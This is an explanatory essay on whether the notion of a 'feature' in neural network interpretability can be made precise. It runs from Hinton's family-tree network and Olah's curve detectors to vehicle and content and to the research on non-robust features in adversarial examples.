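# Can the everyday notion of a feature be made precise for neural networks?

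## Network states, what they represent, and two senses of the word feature

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the details of those steps by adjusting the network's numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs are right for a large set of examples. The trained network often works well but is hard to understand, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens between input and output. Researchers in this field often use the word *feature*. They say that an image classifier "has a feature" for curves or for dog heads, or that a language model has one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They mean, roughly, that something inside the network represents a notable property of the world, and that manipulating this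 representation has sensible effects.

The word "feature" has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions, objected to two, called the third slightly circular, and advised against committing to any definition too soon. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still leaves open what mathematical form a feature takes. Part of the difficulty is conceptual, because it is often unclear whether "feature" means a part of the network or a property of whatever the network's input shows.

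### Layers, neurons and directions

A network works in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and computes a new list from it. One place in that list is a *neuron*. The number that stands there for a given input is the neuron's *activation*, and people use the same word for the whole list. Typically a neuron's number is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before, followed by a simple nonlinear step such as replacing negative values with zero. Real layers can have thousands of neurons, but three are enough to show how researchers read them. Suppose that a layer gives these (invented) activations for four pictures:

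| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 − neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Dog on a sofa | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Cat on a sofa | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Empty road | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No single neuron tells the dogs from the rest. Neuron 1 stands at 4 for the dog on the beach and also for the cat, neuron 2 stands at 1 for the same two pictures, and neuron 3 stands at 1 for the dog on the beach and for the empty road. The last column separates them without error. It is a weighted combination of the three neurons, with the weights $(1, 1, -1)$, and a fixed combination of this kind is a *direction*. The name comes from geometry. Three numbers fix a point in three-dimensional space, so every activation $a$ is a point in the layer's *activation space*, and the weights $w$ are an arrow in the same space. The weighted sum

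$$w \cdot a = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + w_3 a_3$$

grows as the point moves along the arrow. A single neuron is a direction too, namely $(1, 0, 0)$ or one of its siblings, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, point out in the glossary to their essay on the insides of an image classifier.

Elhage and colleagues argue that it sometimes makes no difference whether a network has a separate neuron for dogs. Their argument applies to the table if the layer's three numbers go straight to the next layer. If we replace the third number with the combination in the last column, and change the next layer's weights to undo the replacement, the network gives the same output as before for every possible input, but it now has a "dog neuron". This doesn't work if the layer applies a nonlinear step to each neuron separately, because mixing the numbers before the step and unmixing them after it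 no longer cancel. In such layers there is some reason to expect properties to line up with neurons, though Elhage and colleagues stress that they often do not.

Researchers find weights like $(1, 1, -1)$ by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. They collect activations for pictures with and without dogs and adjust the probe's weights until the weighted sum separates the two groups. With few examples, a probe can separate the groups even if the labels are random. The four activations in the table are points in three dimensions that do not lie in one plane, so for any labelling of them, there is a direction and a threshold that reproduce it. Researchers therefore have to test a probe on pictures they did not use to train it.

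Even then, the probe shows only that the activation contains information about dogs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, notes that a probe may correlate with a concept that the model does not use. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers make an *intervention*, which means that they deliberately change an internal state and observe the effect on the output. In the example, adding the arrow to the cat's activation, $(4, 1, 5)$, gives $(5, 2, 4)$ and raises the reading from 0 to 3. If the later layers use this direction to recognise dogs, the network's score for "dog" should rise. If the score does not change, the probe has probably found information that the network does not use to produce its answer.

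### From the dog to the activation

We assumed that the last column of the table is about dogs. To see how a dog can affect the network's activations, suppose one is standing on a beach. Its coat reflects sunlight, and some of that light passes through a lens and falls on a sensor, which produces a grid of numbers, the pixels. The first layer computes its activation from those pixels, and a few layers later the activation is $(4, 1, 1)$.

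Philosophers call the far end of such a chain *distal* and the near end *proximal*. Being a dog is a distal property because it belongs to a thing in the world. Having a patch of brown pixels with a certain texture is a proximal property because it belongs to the signal the network receives. For a language model, the signal is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the distal properties belong to the people, cities and bridges the text is about.

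The two kinds of property usually occur together, so one can confuse them for a long time without noticing, but either can occur without the other. A dog seen from behind at dusk produces pixels that have little in common with the beach picture, while a good stuffed toy on the same beach might produce almost the same pixels. The network receives only the pixels, so two different scenes that produce identical pixels also produce identical activations.

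The activation may be about something other than pixels, just as people take a smoke alarm to be about smoke in the room even though it responds only to particles in its own chamber. Theories of content try to explain what makes a state represent dogs rather than something that merely correlates with dogs, and philosophers disagree about them. Interpretability researchers face the same problem. Olah and colleagues complain that people in the field often lack clear language for distinguishing a detector of objects from a detector of textures that correlate strongly with those objects.

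### Features in the network and features in the world

Researchers use the word *feature* both for parts of a network and for properties of its input. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, collected examples from two of the best-known papers on interpretability. When Olah and colleagues write that "Early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", the features are parts of the network. When Elhage and colleagues describe an ideal classifier in which each neuron fires only for "a specific visual feature, such as the color red", the feature is in the picture and the neuron responds to it. Both groups also use the word in the other sense. Olah and colleagues mention neurons that recognise dog-related features such as heads, which are parts of the dog rather than the network, and Elhage and colleagues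 at one point call curve detectors a feature.

Williams is perhaps a little hard on them. The post says that Elhage and colleagues count "neurons in sufficiently large models" as features, but in the paper that phrase is the label for a definition of features as properties of the input to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The glossary of *Zoom In* instead defines a feature as a function of the input, in practice a direction, and a *meaningful* feature as one that genuinely responds to a property of the input that a person can put into words. So both groups distinguish what is in the network from what it represents when they define their terms, but they lose the distinction in running prose, where most readers probably pick the word up.

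Discussions of features often mix up two things that philosophers of mind call vehicle and content. The *vehicle* of a representation is the thing inside a system that does the representing, and its *content* is what the vehicle represents. On a map, the lines are vehicles and the territory is the content. In an animal's brain, the firing rate of certain cells might be a vehicle whose content is the presence of a predator. In an image classifier, the candidate vehicles are neurons, or directions and regions in activation space, and the contents are things like dog heads, curves or having fur.

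Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make the distinction between vehicle and content more demanding. For them, a vehicle is an internal component or aspect of activity whose *function* is to encode something outside the system. Vehicles act on one another and together eventually produce the system's behaviour. The content is the task-relevant external condition that makes sense of these interactions. They note that machine learning often uses "representation" more loosely, for any pattern of activation in the middle of a network. By their stricter standard, the direction $(1, 1, -1)$ is not a vehicle just because a probe can use it to detect dogs; it must also function in the network as an encoding of something outside it.

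"External" can cover more than one kind of content. A dog in front of the camera is external to the model, and so is a curve in the pixel grid. Elhage and colleagues' examples of features of the input (red, a left-facing curve, a dog snout) include some that are more proximal and some that are more distal. Defining "feature" as the content rather than the vehicle therefore doesn't settle whether features are in the signal or in the world that produced it.

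### What is represented, and what carries it

By separating the two senses, Williams splits what had seemed to be one research question into two. The first, about content, is what a network represents, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. The second, about vehicles, is which parts of the network do the representing, and in which layer. Williams and colleagues give examples of both from language models. Questions about content include whether a model represents causal facts about real things or only syntax and which words tend to occur together, and whether it represents properties of its user. Questions about vehicles include when a model relies on single neurons and when on directions that run across many, and how the vehicles for an object and a property combine into a vehicle for a fact.

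What a network represents (the content) and the network state that represents it (the vehicle) can vary independently, as they do in the classifier that Olah and colleagues studied. One of its layers contains a neuron for cars. The next layer spreads the same information over several neurons that seem to respond mainly to dogs, so the same content has a different vehicle there. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so one candidate vehicle has several contents.

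A definition of "feature" can specify the vehicle and leave its content open. If features are directions, for example, we can pick out $(1, 1, -1)$ in the table precisely and still not know whether the reading follows dogs, long snouts or dog collars, any of which could fit the four pictures. Even with proof that a network represents dogs, we would not know whether to look for that representation in a neuron, along a direction or on a curved surface in activation space. Vehicle and content are not wholly separate questions, though. If a vehicle is by definition something that has a content, nobody can show that a direction is a vehicle without making at least a rough claim about what it represents. In practice researchers make that claim by labelling the direction, and the label is often the least tested part of the result.

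Even in the inner sense, "feature" can refer to several different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists, among other things, individual neurons, linear directions and the nodes of *circuits*, which are subnetworks that account for some behaviour. Researchers can intervene on all of them. The paper attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network, rather than carelessness.

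In their survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish concepts from features. A *concept* is a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified in different contexts, whether or not humans have a name for it. A *feature* is a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is both predictive of the concept and causally relevant to it. This distinction is close to the one between content and vehicle, and the definition of a feature requires the two kinds of evidence that probes and interventions supply. Concepts match content less closely than features match vehicles. A unit of information about dogs is not the property of being a dog, and the definition does not specify whether the information has to concern animals or could concern pixels.

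Researchers have found a direction in a language model's internal states that steers the model towards or away from refusing requests. That success does not show that the direction captures all of refusal, or that no other structure in the model carries it.

### Units found by statistics and units found by effect

A commenter on Williams's post accepts the distinction but doubts that it causes most of the trouble. The commenter argues that in both senses, a feature is one of the parts into which someone has divided a whole, and these parts can combine with each other. In the commenter's view, it is harder to distinguish features that people found by their local statistical properties from those they found by their impact on the entire computation.

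A researcher can look for features by their statistics, recording a layer's activations on many inputs and searching for regularities, such as directions that are strongly active on a few inputs and inactive on the rest. This doesn't require looking at the later layers. A researcher can also look for features by their effect, asking which quantities the rest of the network uses to produce its output. The Alignment Forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* gives a toy case where the two approaches could disagree. A network classifies pictures as red cubes, blue cubes, red eggs or blue eggs. Suppose that one layer holds two variables, redness and cubeness, and the next layer combines them into the answer. The layer has two main features in terms of the computation. But a method that tries to describe each picture with as few active units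 as possible may well find four, one for each kind of object, since each object then needs only one unit. Given enough units, it might even assign one to every picture. This thought experiment assumes that the layer also carries other information that makes the two variables a poor summary of the activations, which is plausible for a layer in a large network.

The commenter seems to be right that this ambiguity is the harder of the two to clear up. If a sentence confuses vehicle and content, one can usually tell by replacing "feature" with "detector" or "property" and seeing which reads wrong. But "the red-cube feature" reads fine with either replacement, and it remains unclear whether the network computes with redness or with four separate object variables. If it computes with redness, lowering that one variable should change its answers from red to blue for both cubes and eggs. If it computes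 with four object variables, a researcher could lower the one for red cubes without changing the answers about red eggs.

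## The everyday notion of a feature in the work of Hinton and Olah

The loose way researchers now talk about features is older than interpretability. In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists built small networks of neurons, which they called units, as models of memory and reasoning. To explain how such a network could represent a person, an animal or a word, they relied on features, which they did not define.

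### Patterns over many units

The simplest way for a network to represent things is to give each its own unit, one for chimpanzees, one for gorillas and so on. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called this a *local* representation in *Distributed Representations* (1986) and argued for an alternative, the *distributed* representation, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing and each unit takes part in representing many things.

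Their main argument concerns generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing some of the connections leading out of the active units. In a local scheme, this affects only the chimpanzee unit. In a distributed scheme, the gorilla pattern shares many active units with the chimpanzee pattern, so the change also makes the network more likely to answer that gorillas like onions. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training weakens the connections to onions from the units that all apes share, but the connections from the units that set chimpanzees apart remain.

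This gives sensible results only if the shared units correspond to something that apes have in common. Hinton and colleagues describe each active unit as representing a "microfeature" of the item, and note that any set of microfeatures can define a type, such as apes or pets. So a single unit may still stand for a single property, even though the chimpanzee has no unit of its own.

But a distributed representation doesn't guarantee that anyone can say what its units mean. In one simulation, Hinton and his colleagues trained a network to link the spellings of 20 three-letter words to 20 randomly chosen meanings through a middle layer of 20 units, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing one middle unit typically made the network slightly worse at several words, whereas a local scheme would have lost one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in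 83 of those failures it produced exactly the meaning of a different word. Since the meanings were random, a middle unit probably stood for little beyond an arbitrary group of words.

### The family-tree network

In most earlier demonstrations of this kind of generalisation, the experimenter had chosen the patterns so that similar things had similar patterns. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Hinton tested whether training alone could produce suitable patterns. He drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Twelve relationships (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece) connect the people, and 104 triples of the form *person 1, relationship, person 2* contain all the facts. Some triples follow from others. The lecture *Learning to predict the next word* gives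 the example that if Colin has father James and mother Victoria, then James has wife Victoria.

The network receives a person and a relationship and has to produce the third term. Person 1 is represented by 24 input units, exactly one of which is on at a time. Colin's code is therefore no more similar to his sister's than to that of an Italian grandfather. Hinton chose this code to remove any cue to the right properties. The 24 units feed into a layer of only six, and the 12 units for relationships feed into another six. Two further layers, of 12 and 6 units, lead to 24 output units, one for each possible answer. More than one answer can be correct. Colin has two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer, so two output units should come on for "Colin, has-aunt".

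Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 triples, going through them 1,500 times. He used back-propagation, which calculates how the error depends on each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After every adjustment he also shrank all the weights by 0.2%. He did this to make them easier to interpret, because a weight then stays large only if it helps to reduce the error. Without the shrinking, the error still became negligible after 573 passes.

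It is unusually easy to find out what the first six units respond to. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. The input unit for the current person is 1 and the others are 0, so the total is just the weight from that person plus the constant. Hinton could therefore plot the 24 weights into a unit to see how it responds to every person the network can receive.

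Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Most of the other units ignore nationality, so an English person has nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the same place in the other tree. Unit 2 encodes generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and unit 6 encodes a person's branch of the family. These properties would help the network narrow down an answer. Of the 24 possible answers to "Colin, has-aunt", 12 are English, 6 of those belong to the generation above Colin's, and 3 of those are women. The network then only has to exclude Victoria, his mother.

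None of the six units encodes the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He attributes this to the fact that each of the twelve relationships already determines the sex of person 2 (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of person 1 adds no useful information. One of the six units for relationships does encode the sex of person 2. He suggests that including a relationship like "spouse", which can refer to a man or a woman, would have made training more likely to produce an encoding of the sex of person 1 as well.

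Generations were implicit in the triples, since a father is always one generation above his child, but no input or output unit stood for them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe the same network and write that such hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". In a single caption they use "features" both for what the hidden units capture (the content) and for what does the capturing (the vehicle), so the word was ambiguous from the start.

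People chose the names "nationality", "generation" and "branch" by looking at the weights with the family trees in mind. Neither paper names the other three units. Hinton was aware that naming a unit raises a problem. Earlier in his paper, he imagines a unit for the property *old* and remarks that one can avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network understands what *old* means by simply listing the people for whom the unit is active. On this view, a unit divides the people into two groups, and a good set of units divides them in ways that make the regularities of the domain easy to express.

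The four triples that Hinton had held back test whether the learned patterns capture those regularities. He ran the whole procedure twice from different random weights, and the network answered all four correctly in one run and three of the four in the other. Rumelhart and colleagues mention only that it generalised correctly to all four. The test is hard because, during training, person 1 in each held-out triple had never occurred with the right answer and had occurred with other answers. A method that relied on direct correlations between the two people would therefore have done very badly. Still, seven correct answers out of eight is not much evidence, and Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, later reported a different method that generalised better than any published before it on a task about family relationships. The test also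 doesn't examine any particular unit. To check the label on unit 2, one could set it to its grandparent value while the input is Colin and see whether the answers move up a generation. Neither paper reports an experiment of this kind.

### Curve detectors

Thirty-four years later, Olah and colleagues looked for nameable properties inside InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Their essay makes three claims, which they call speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be rigorously studied and understood. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image classifiers, but they describe their evidence for the third claim as anecdotal.

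The claim about features was controversial. Some researchers thought it almost trivial that certain neurons have a meaning, while others thought that image classifiers respond mainly to texture and that neurons only appeared to have meanings. The follow-up *Curve Detectors* presents its detailed study of one family of neurons as a way to settle whether networks contain features that track "articulable properties of images". Curves were a sensible place to start because they lie between edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect, and things like ears and faces, which many doubted networks detect.

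These neurons are in an early layer and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and four of them concern the pictures that make the neurons fire. If one repeatedly adjusts an image to make such a neuron fire more, the image fills with curves. The photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation, while those that excite it moderately tend to contain worse curves or curves at a slightly different angle. The neuron also responds to artificial drawings of curves with various backgrounds, but only when the curves are near its orientation, and it does not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. Finally, if one slowly rotates a photograph that excites the neuron,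 it stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts.

The other three arguments come from the weights. A curve detector takes most of its input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights from those with a similar orientation are positive and laid out along a curve, so the later detector responds to short pieces of curve in the right places. Detectors of the opposite orientation are connected to it by negative weights. In the next layers, the neurons that take input from the curve detectors detect shapes that involve curves, such as circles and spirals. When the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their explanation of how it works, the result behaved much like the original.

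This is far more evidence than Hinton had for unit 2, but more is needed because nobody can list every photograph the way he could list all 24 people. Olah and colleagues conclude that curves cause the neurons to fire, that each neuron has its own orientation, and that any other causes are rare or weaker. None of their seven arguments, as presented, involves changing a curve detector's activation and recording the effect on the classifier's answer. Their evidence about how the network uses the curve detectors comes from reading the connections to later neurons.

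Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to dog heads facing in any direction, and they regard the combination of optimised images and photographs as quite strong evidence on its own. But they also warn that a detector of fur texture could correlate highly with a detector of dog bodies. The circuit behind the dog-head neuron counts against the idea that it responds to texture alone. The circuit has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other and are combined only at the end. So the neuron's response depends on how the eyes, fur and snout are arranged, not just on whether they are present. However, a good stuffed toy has the same arrangement, so the circuit doesn't settle whether the neuron represents dogs or a doglike appearance.

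The researchers did not expect to find some of the features they labelled. They were at first confused by a family of neurons that respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They now think these neurons help the network find the edges of objects in front of blurred backgrounds. They had no name for this property, so they coined "high-low frequency detectors". This is some reassurance that people don't simply read their own categories into the weights, although a person still decided that this description was right.

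### The neuron for cats and cars

In the family-tree network each unit was active for many people, but the units that Hinton named each followed one property. By contrast, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. Olah and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the neuron responds to something subtle that these things have in common, such as a rounded shape with two bright spots. They call such neurons *polysemantic*.

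Neurons with several meanings make a network's weights hard to read. The weight between a curve detector and a circle detector makes sense because each neuron has one meaning. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a reader can't consider them separately.

Polysemantic neurons are also why the essay refers to directions. If one neuron can serve several properties and several neurons can share one property, it is natural to look for a combination of neurons that tracks only that property. Olah and colleagues suspect that networks share neurons in this way to represent more properties than they have neurons for, which they call superposition. The network would still have a feature for cat faces, but no single neuron would represent it on its own. Features could therefore still be the basic units of a network,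 but they would be harder to identify. A layer has a fixed list of neurons that one can check one at a time, but it has infinitely many directions, and the essay gives no general rule for telling which of them are features.

### Three meanings in present use

Three years later, in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) again introduced features by example, such as a car detector or a floppy-ear detector. In answer to an audience question, he said that defining a feature is extremely hard and that he had no compelling definition. He then went through several possible definitions, which correspond to three meanings that the word now has in the field.

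In the everyday or folk notion, a feature is a property of the input that people can understand and that the network represents in a form people can manipulate. Researchers usually mean this when they discuss what they have found in a particular model. Hinton's unit for generation and Olah's curve detectors are examples. Philosophers have begun to build on this notion too. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) hold that a language model has conceptual understanding when it forms features as directions in its activation space. Olah is uneasy with this notion as a definition because he doesn't want the definition to depend on humans.

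In another sense, a feature is a basic unit of the network's computation. Olah said he believes this is what features are, although he doesn't know how to define it properly. Earlier in the talk he had compared a trained network to a compiled program whose source code is missing. In that comparison, features correspond to the program's variables, and the pictures and labels that researchers attach to neurons are only variable names. A programmer can rename a variable from `age` to `generation` and the program will run as before, so the name alone is no evidence of what the variable stands for.

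Theorists often use the word in another way, assuming that the features are given. In the toy models that Olah recommended as the best illustration, the experimenters feed a small network a list of numbers and stipulate that each number is a feature. They can then study precisely how the network stores the features when there are more of them than neurons. This is a reasonable way to do theory, but researchers can't use it to find out which features a real image classifier has, because nobody has specified those in advance.

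People can easily slide from one of these meanings to another because a curve detector seems to fit all of them. But a basic unit of computation need not be a property that anyone would recognise. The post *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that a network might compute entirely by manipulating a set of elementary variables, many of which don't correspond to any especially interpretable concept. Those that don't would be features in the computational sense but not in the everyday sense. The reverse could also happen if people recognised a property in some direction that was only a by-product of the variables the network actually uses.

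### Five requirements for a definition

A precise version of the everyday notion should keep what made the examples from Hinton and Olah interesting. A feature should represent something in the world, be carried by something inside the network, be used in the computation, and be capable of misrepresenting. The definition should also not count everything as a feature.

Unit 2 shows why a feature needs a content in the world. The input code doesn't include generation, so if the unit is about generation, it is about a fact concerning the families rather than the signal. Hinton suggests listing the people for whom a unit is active, but this avoids the question of what the unit is about. The members of each generation in his families are presumably of similar age, so the same list fits "generation" and "age" equally well. The list also doesn't determine how the unit ought to respond to a twenty-fifth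 person. Some features may have contents in the signal, such as a curve in an image, but a definition has to allow for contents beyond it.

The missing unit for sex shows why the definition must also mention a vehicle. Colin's sex is a fact about the family, and the training triples reveal it by describing him as a son and a brother, but Hinton found no unit that encodes it for person 1. A definition based only on the world or the data would attribute to the network a feature it may not have. The vehicle need not be a single unit, as the cat and car neuron shows, and some combination of the six units may still vary with sex. The definition should specify whether such a combination would be enough.

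Suppose someone cut every connection from the curve detectors to later layers. The neurons would still fire at curves, and the arguments from pictures would still hold, but their firing would no longer affect how the network classifies a photograph. This is why a feature needs a use in the computation. Olah and colleagues seem to have seen this, since they checked which later neurons receive input from the curve detectors.

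The possibility of error matters for neurons like the one that responds to cats and cars. If that neuron represents only cat faces, firing at a car is an error, but if it represents both cat faces and car fronts, the same firing is correct. Olah and colleagues allow that a meaningful feature may be noisy, and they distinguish a noisy detector from a polysemantic one. That distinction makes sense only if some firings can be wrong. If a neuron represented whatever makes it fire, no neuron could be noisy, and this one would be a perfectly accurate detector of cat faces, car fronts and cat legs.

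Finally, a definition should exclude most things. In the input layer of the family-tree network, if the units for Colin, Maria and Charles are given a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0, the weighted sum is 1 for those three people and 0 for everyone else. The same method works for any set of people, so the layer contains a direction for each of the $2^{24}$ sets, nearly 17 million in all. If all of these directions were features, the network would have had a feature for each generation before Hinton trained it, and his finding about unit 2 would not have been a discovery.

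## Features as functions of the input

One way to make the everyday notion of a feature precise is to specify which properties of the input count as features. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, any property of the input that people can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The third definition mentions neurons, but only as a way to pick out properties of the input.

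### Any function, or any property that people understand

A function of the input is a rule that assigns a number to every possible input. The furriness of a picture is one, if someone specifies how to calculate it from the pixels. The brightness of the 40th pixel minus that of the 900th is another. This definition of a feature doesn't refer to any particular network, so all networks that take the same inputs have the same features, even before training. The definition also allows far too many features. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels can take $2^{100}$ forms, so there are $2^{2^{100}}$ ways to sort such pictures into two groups, each of which is a function.

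Elhage and colleagues object that the features researchers find seem more special than arbitrary functions of the input. "Cat" and "car" look like two features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures of features. But the mixtures are also functions of the input, and the originals can be recovered from them (half the sum of the two mixtures is "cat"). Nothing in the mathematics of functions makes one pair more basic than the other.

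Requiring features to be properties that people understand excludes the mixtures, but it makes the definition depend on what people happen to understand. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, which might discover an important chemical structure that nobody understands at first. On this definition, AlphaFold would gain a feature once a chemist understood the structure, even though none of its weights had changed. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which puzzled their discoverers at first, are a milder case.

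### Useful features and robust features

We can narrow the set of functions without asking what people understand by keeping only those that help with a task. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* to explain *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier fail. They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1. They then ask how well each function predicts the right answer.

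Suppose the task is to tell dogs (label $y = +1$) from cats ($y = -1$). A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures $x$ and their labels. The product is positive whenever $f(x)$ has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature is simply one that correlates with the label. A useful feature is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the most harmful permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

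$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

The set $\Delta(x)$ contains the permitted changes, typically small adjustments to the pixels. A *useful, non-robust* feature correlates with the label on ordinary pictures, but its second average is negative.

An invented example shows how a feature can be very useful but not robust. Suppose one corner pixel is +1 in 90% of dog pictures and −1 in the rest, with these proportions reversed for cats. Another 10,000 pixels each vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of +0.02 for dogs and −0.02 for cats. The adversary may change each pixel by up to 0.1.

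| Feature | Average of $y \cdot f(x)$ | Same average after the worst change | Pictures it classifies correctly before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner pixel | 0.80 | 0.70 | 90% |
| Mean of the 10,000 pixels | 0.89 | −3.58 | 98% |

A shift of 0.02 is too small to see in pixels that vary this much. But averaging 10,000 pixels reduces the noise to 0.01, so the mean predicts the label better than the corner pixel does. The adversary can easily attack the mean by moving all 10,000 pixels by 0.1 in the same direction, which shifts it five times as far as the label does.

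A classifier trained only to be accurate should therefore use the mean. Ilyas and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, and that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than anything else that predicts equally well. Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes people decide to count as small, which is why Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon.

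### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features by building training sets in which such features were the only valid signal. They took a training picture, say of a dog, chose another class, such as cat, and adjusted the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat. They then labeled the picture "cat", though it still looked like a dog to people. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new classifier on the result and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

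They chose the new labels in two ways. In one set, the new label was random, so the visible content of a picture was almost useless for predicting its label. In the other, the original class determined the new label, so that all dogs might be relabeled as cats and all cats as ships. A classifier that relied on visible properties would learn to label every dog a cat and would fail on the ordinary test pictures. The two columns below give the test accuracy for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and for a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection.

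| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy is the most striking figure, because guessing would give 10% and everything a person can see in those training pictures points to the wrong answer. The new classifier must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for unaltered photographs. So photographs contain properties that predict what they show but that no person would call salient.

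Different networks also seem to learn similar non-robust features. An adversarial example made to fool one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the last of these training sets. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made to fool the original network.

### Later work on the experiment

In a published response, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the alterations might contain faint traces of robust features. Pushing a dog picture towards "cat" may make it very slightly more catlike in a visible way, and if the labels are otherwise random, a classifier can learn from even a very slight trend. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. With the random labels, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, so robust features explain at least that much of the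 result. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10.) With the fixed relabelling, the linear classifier reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so robust features do not appear to explain the 43.7% result.

Not all adversarial examples depend on useful features, though. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that do not fool other networks, and a new classifier trained on them learns nothing that generalises. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to rule out such examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) again argues for separating the two kinds.

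It is less clear what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many of them respond to small but highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, they are less foreign to human perception than the experiment suggests.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust features should count as features. They argue that a truly useful feature should help with any reasonable way of learning, not just with predicting labels. Using another method from Ilyas and colleagues, they made a non-robust set of pictures, which preserved only what an ordinary classifier responds to, and a robust set, which preserved only what a robustly trained classifier responds to. They then trained new networks on each set in four ways, one with labels and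 three without (for example, by having the network fill in hidden patches of a picture). For each way of training, they put a simple classifier on top of the network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy it reached when the network had learned from natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On a second collection of pictures, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they help only with the kind of training they came from.

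Training with labels doesn't fully explain why the non-robust features failed to carry over. The robust features came from networks trained with labels too, yet they remained useful elsewhere. Li and colleagues also took non-robust features from networks trained without labels and found that these did not carry over either. The 43.7% result is still valid, since the features do predict labels on new photographs. But their failure elsewhere shows that being useful for one task is a weak reason to regard a function as a basic property of pictures.

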